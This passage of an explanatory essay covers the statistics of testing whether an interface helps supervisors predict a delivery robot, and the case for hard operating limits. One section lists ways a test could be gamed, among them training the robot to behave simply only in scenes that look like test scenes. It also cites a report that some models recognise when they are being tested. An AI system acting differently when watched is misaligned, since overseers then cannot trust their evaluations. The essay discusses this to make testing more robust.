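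Suppose that supervisors are right 70% of the time without the interface, and the company wants to know whether it raises this to 80%. (That would be a normalised simulatability gain of one third.) Each group needs roughly this many predictions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.8. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the interface makes no difference, the test will wrongly detect a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the interface raises accuracy to 80%, the test will detect the improvement four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 predictions per group. Detecting a rise to only 75% would take about 1,250 per group.

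The formula assumes that the predictions are independent. Ten predictions by the same supervisor aren't, because a supervisor who understands the robot well will tend to get most of them right. The usual correction multiplies the number of predictions needed by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number per person and r is the correlation between two predictions by the same person. With ten predictions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 55 supervisors instead of 29. The test also needs many different scenes, since even hundreds of predictions about three scenes are little evidence of how well supervisors can predict the robot in a new one.

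An interface can improve predictions and still fall short of the contract's 80% threshold. If the group with the interface gets exactly 80% of 290 independent predictions right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 75% to 85%. To show with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is above 80%, the group would have to score about 84%.

The scenes must be unusual because in ordinary ones people can base their predictions on what the robot normally does. Suppose unusual scenes make up 5% of the robot's work, and supervisors predict 98% of the ordinary ones correctly with or without the interface. If the test used this mixture of scenes, the same improvement would raise overall accuracy only from 96.6% to 97.1%, and detecting it would take about 19,000 predictions per group.

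### Testing reliance separately

A supervisor may correctly predict that the robot will drive through a flooded crossing but not realise that the water will ruin it. The company therefore needs a second test, in which supervisors decide whether to let the robot go ahead and testers measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

Testers can measure over-reliance only when the robot makes a mistake. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of mistakes that supervisors allow takes about 380 mistakes per group. If the robot makes a mistake in one scene out of 20, that means nearly 7,700 scenes per group. Testers could choose scenes in which the robot fails more often, but supervisors who keep seeing failures will probably be more alert than they are at work. The programmers in the coding-agent experiment seemed to be more alert just after a visible fault.

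### Passing without being understood

An interface could pass the prediction test just by announcing the robot's next action. A similar announcement may be all a driver needs when the car is about to change lanes. But such announcements don't help a supervisor who has to choose a route before the robot has decided anything, so they must be hidden during the supervisor's test.

The developer could also make the robot call for help in every unusual scene. Supervisors would soon predict this perfectly, but the robot would deliver very little, so the contract needs a minimum success rate for deliveries too. Or the developer could guess what the test scenes will look like and train the robot to behave simply in those, leaving it erratic elsewhere.

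Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the American standards agency NIST (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Testers can make cheating harder by choosing the scenes after the developer has finished the software and by asking for predictions several actions ahead. The company can also keep comparing supervisors' predictions with the robots' actions once the robots are in service.

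### The costs, and the case for limits instead

Making a robot predictable may make it perform worse. If every trip were 7% longer, like the legible path in the earlier example, a robot that spent all its time travelling would make about 6.5% fewer deliveries. A developer might also have to give up a better controller because nobody can predict what it will do.

Explanations can also reveal secrets. Winfield and colleagues warn that transparency can conflict with security and privacy, and give the example of a toy robot whose explanations might disclose personal information about a child. If a delivery robot explains what makes it stop, thieves can use that information to stop it. Explanations also take users' time, and Rao and colleagues list reducing the burden on users as an open question in monitoring AI systems.

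The company could instead put strict limits on what the robot can do. A robot that can't exceed walking pace or leave approved pavements will do less damage, whatever its reasons for acting. Suppose the limits reduce the loss from a failure from 99 times the gain from a success to 4 times. By the reliance rule, the robot then has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 99%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 14 independent trials without a failure, compared with about 300 for the 99% requirement. Limits therefore strengthen Shen's case for judging a system by testing it.

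Many executives seem to want limits on what agents can do. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in governing AI. About 80% rated safeguards that automatically block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. In ten interviews, specialists cared more about controlling what agents do than about how the models work internally. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and their survey didn't test whether these measures prevent harm.

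Limits work only against dangers that someone has thought of, and stopping isn't always safe. Stopped robotaxis, for example, have blocked streets in San Francisco. Limits can replace much of the interpretability requirement for a slow delivery robot, but less for driver assistance. A system that switches off in thick fog returns control to the driver when driving is hardest, so the driver still has to know in advance when it will switch off.
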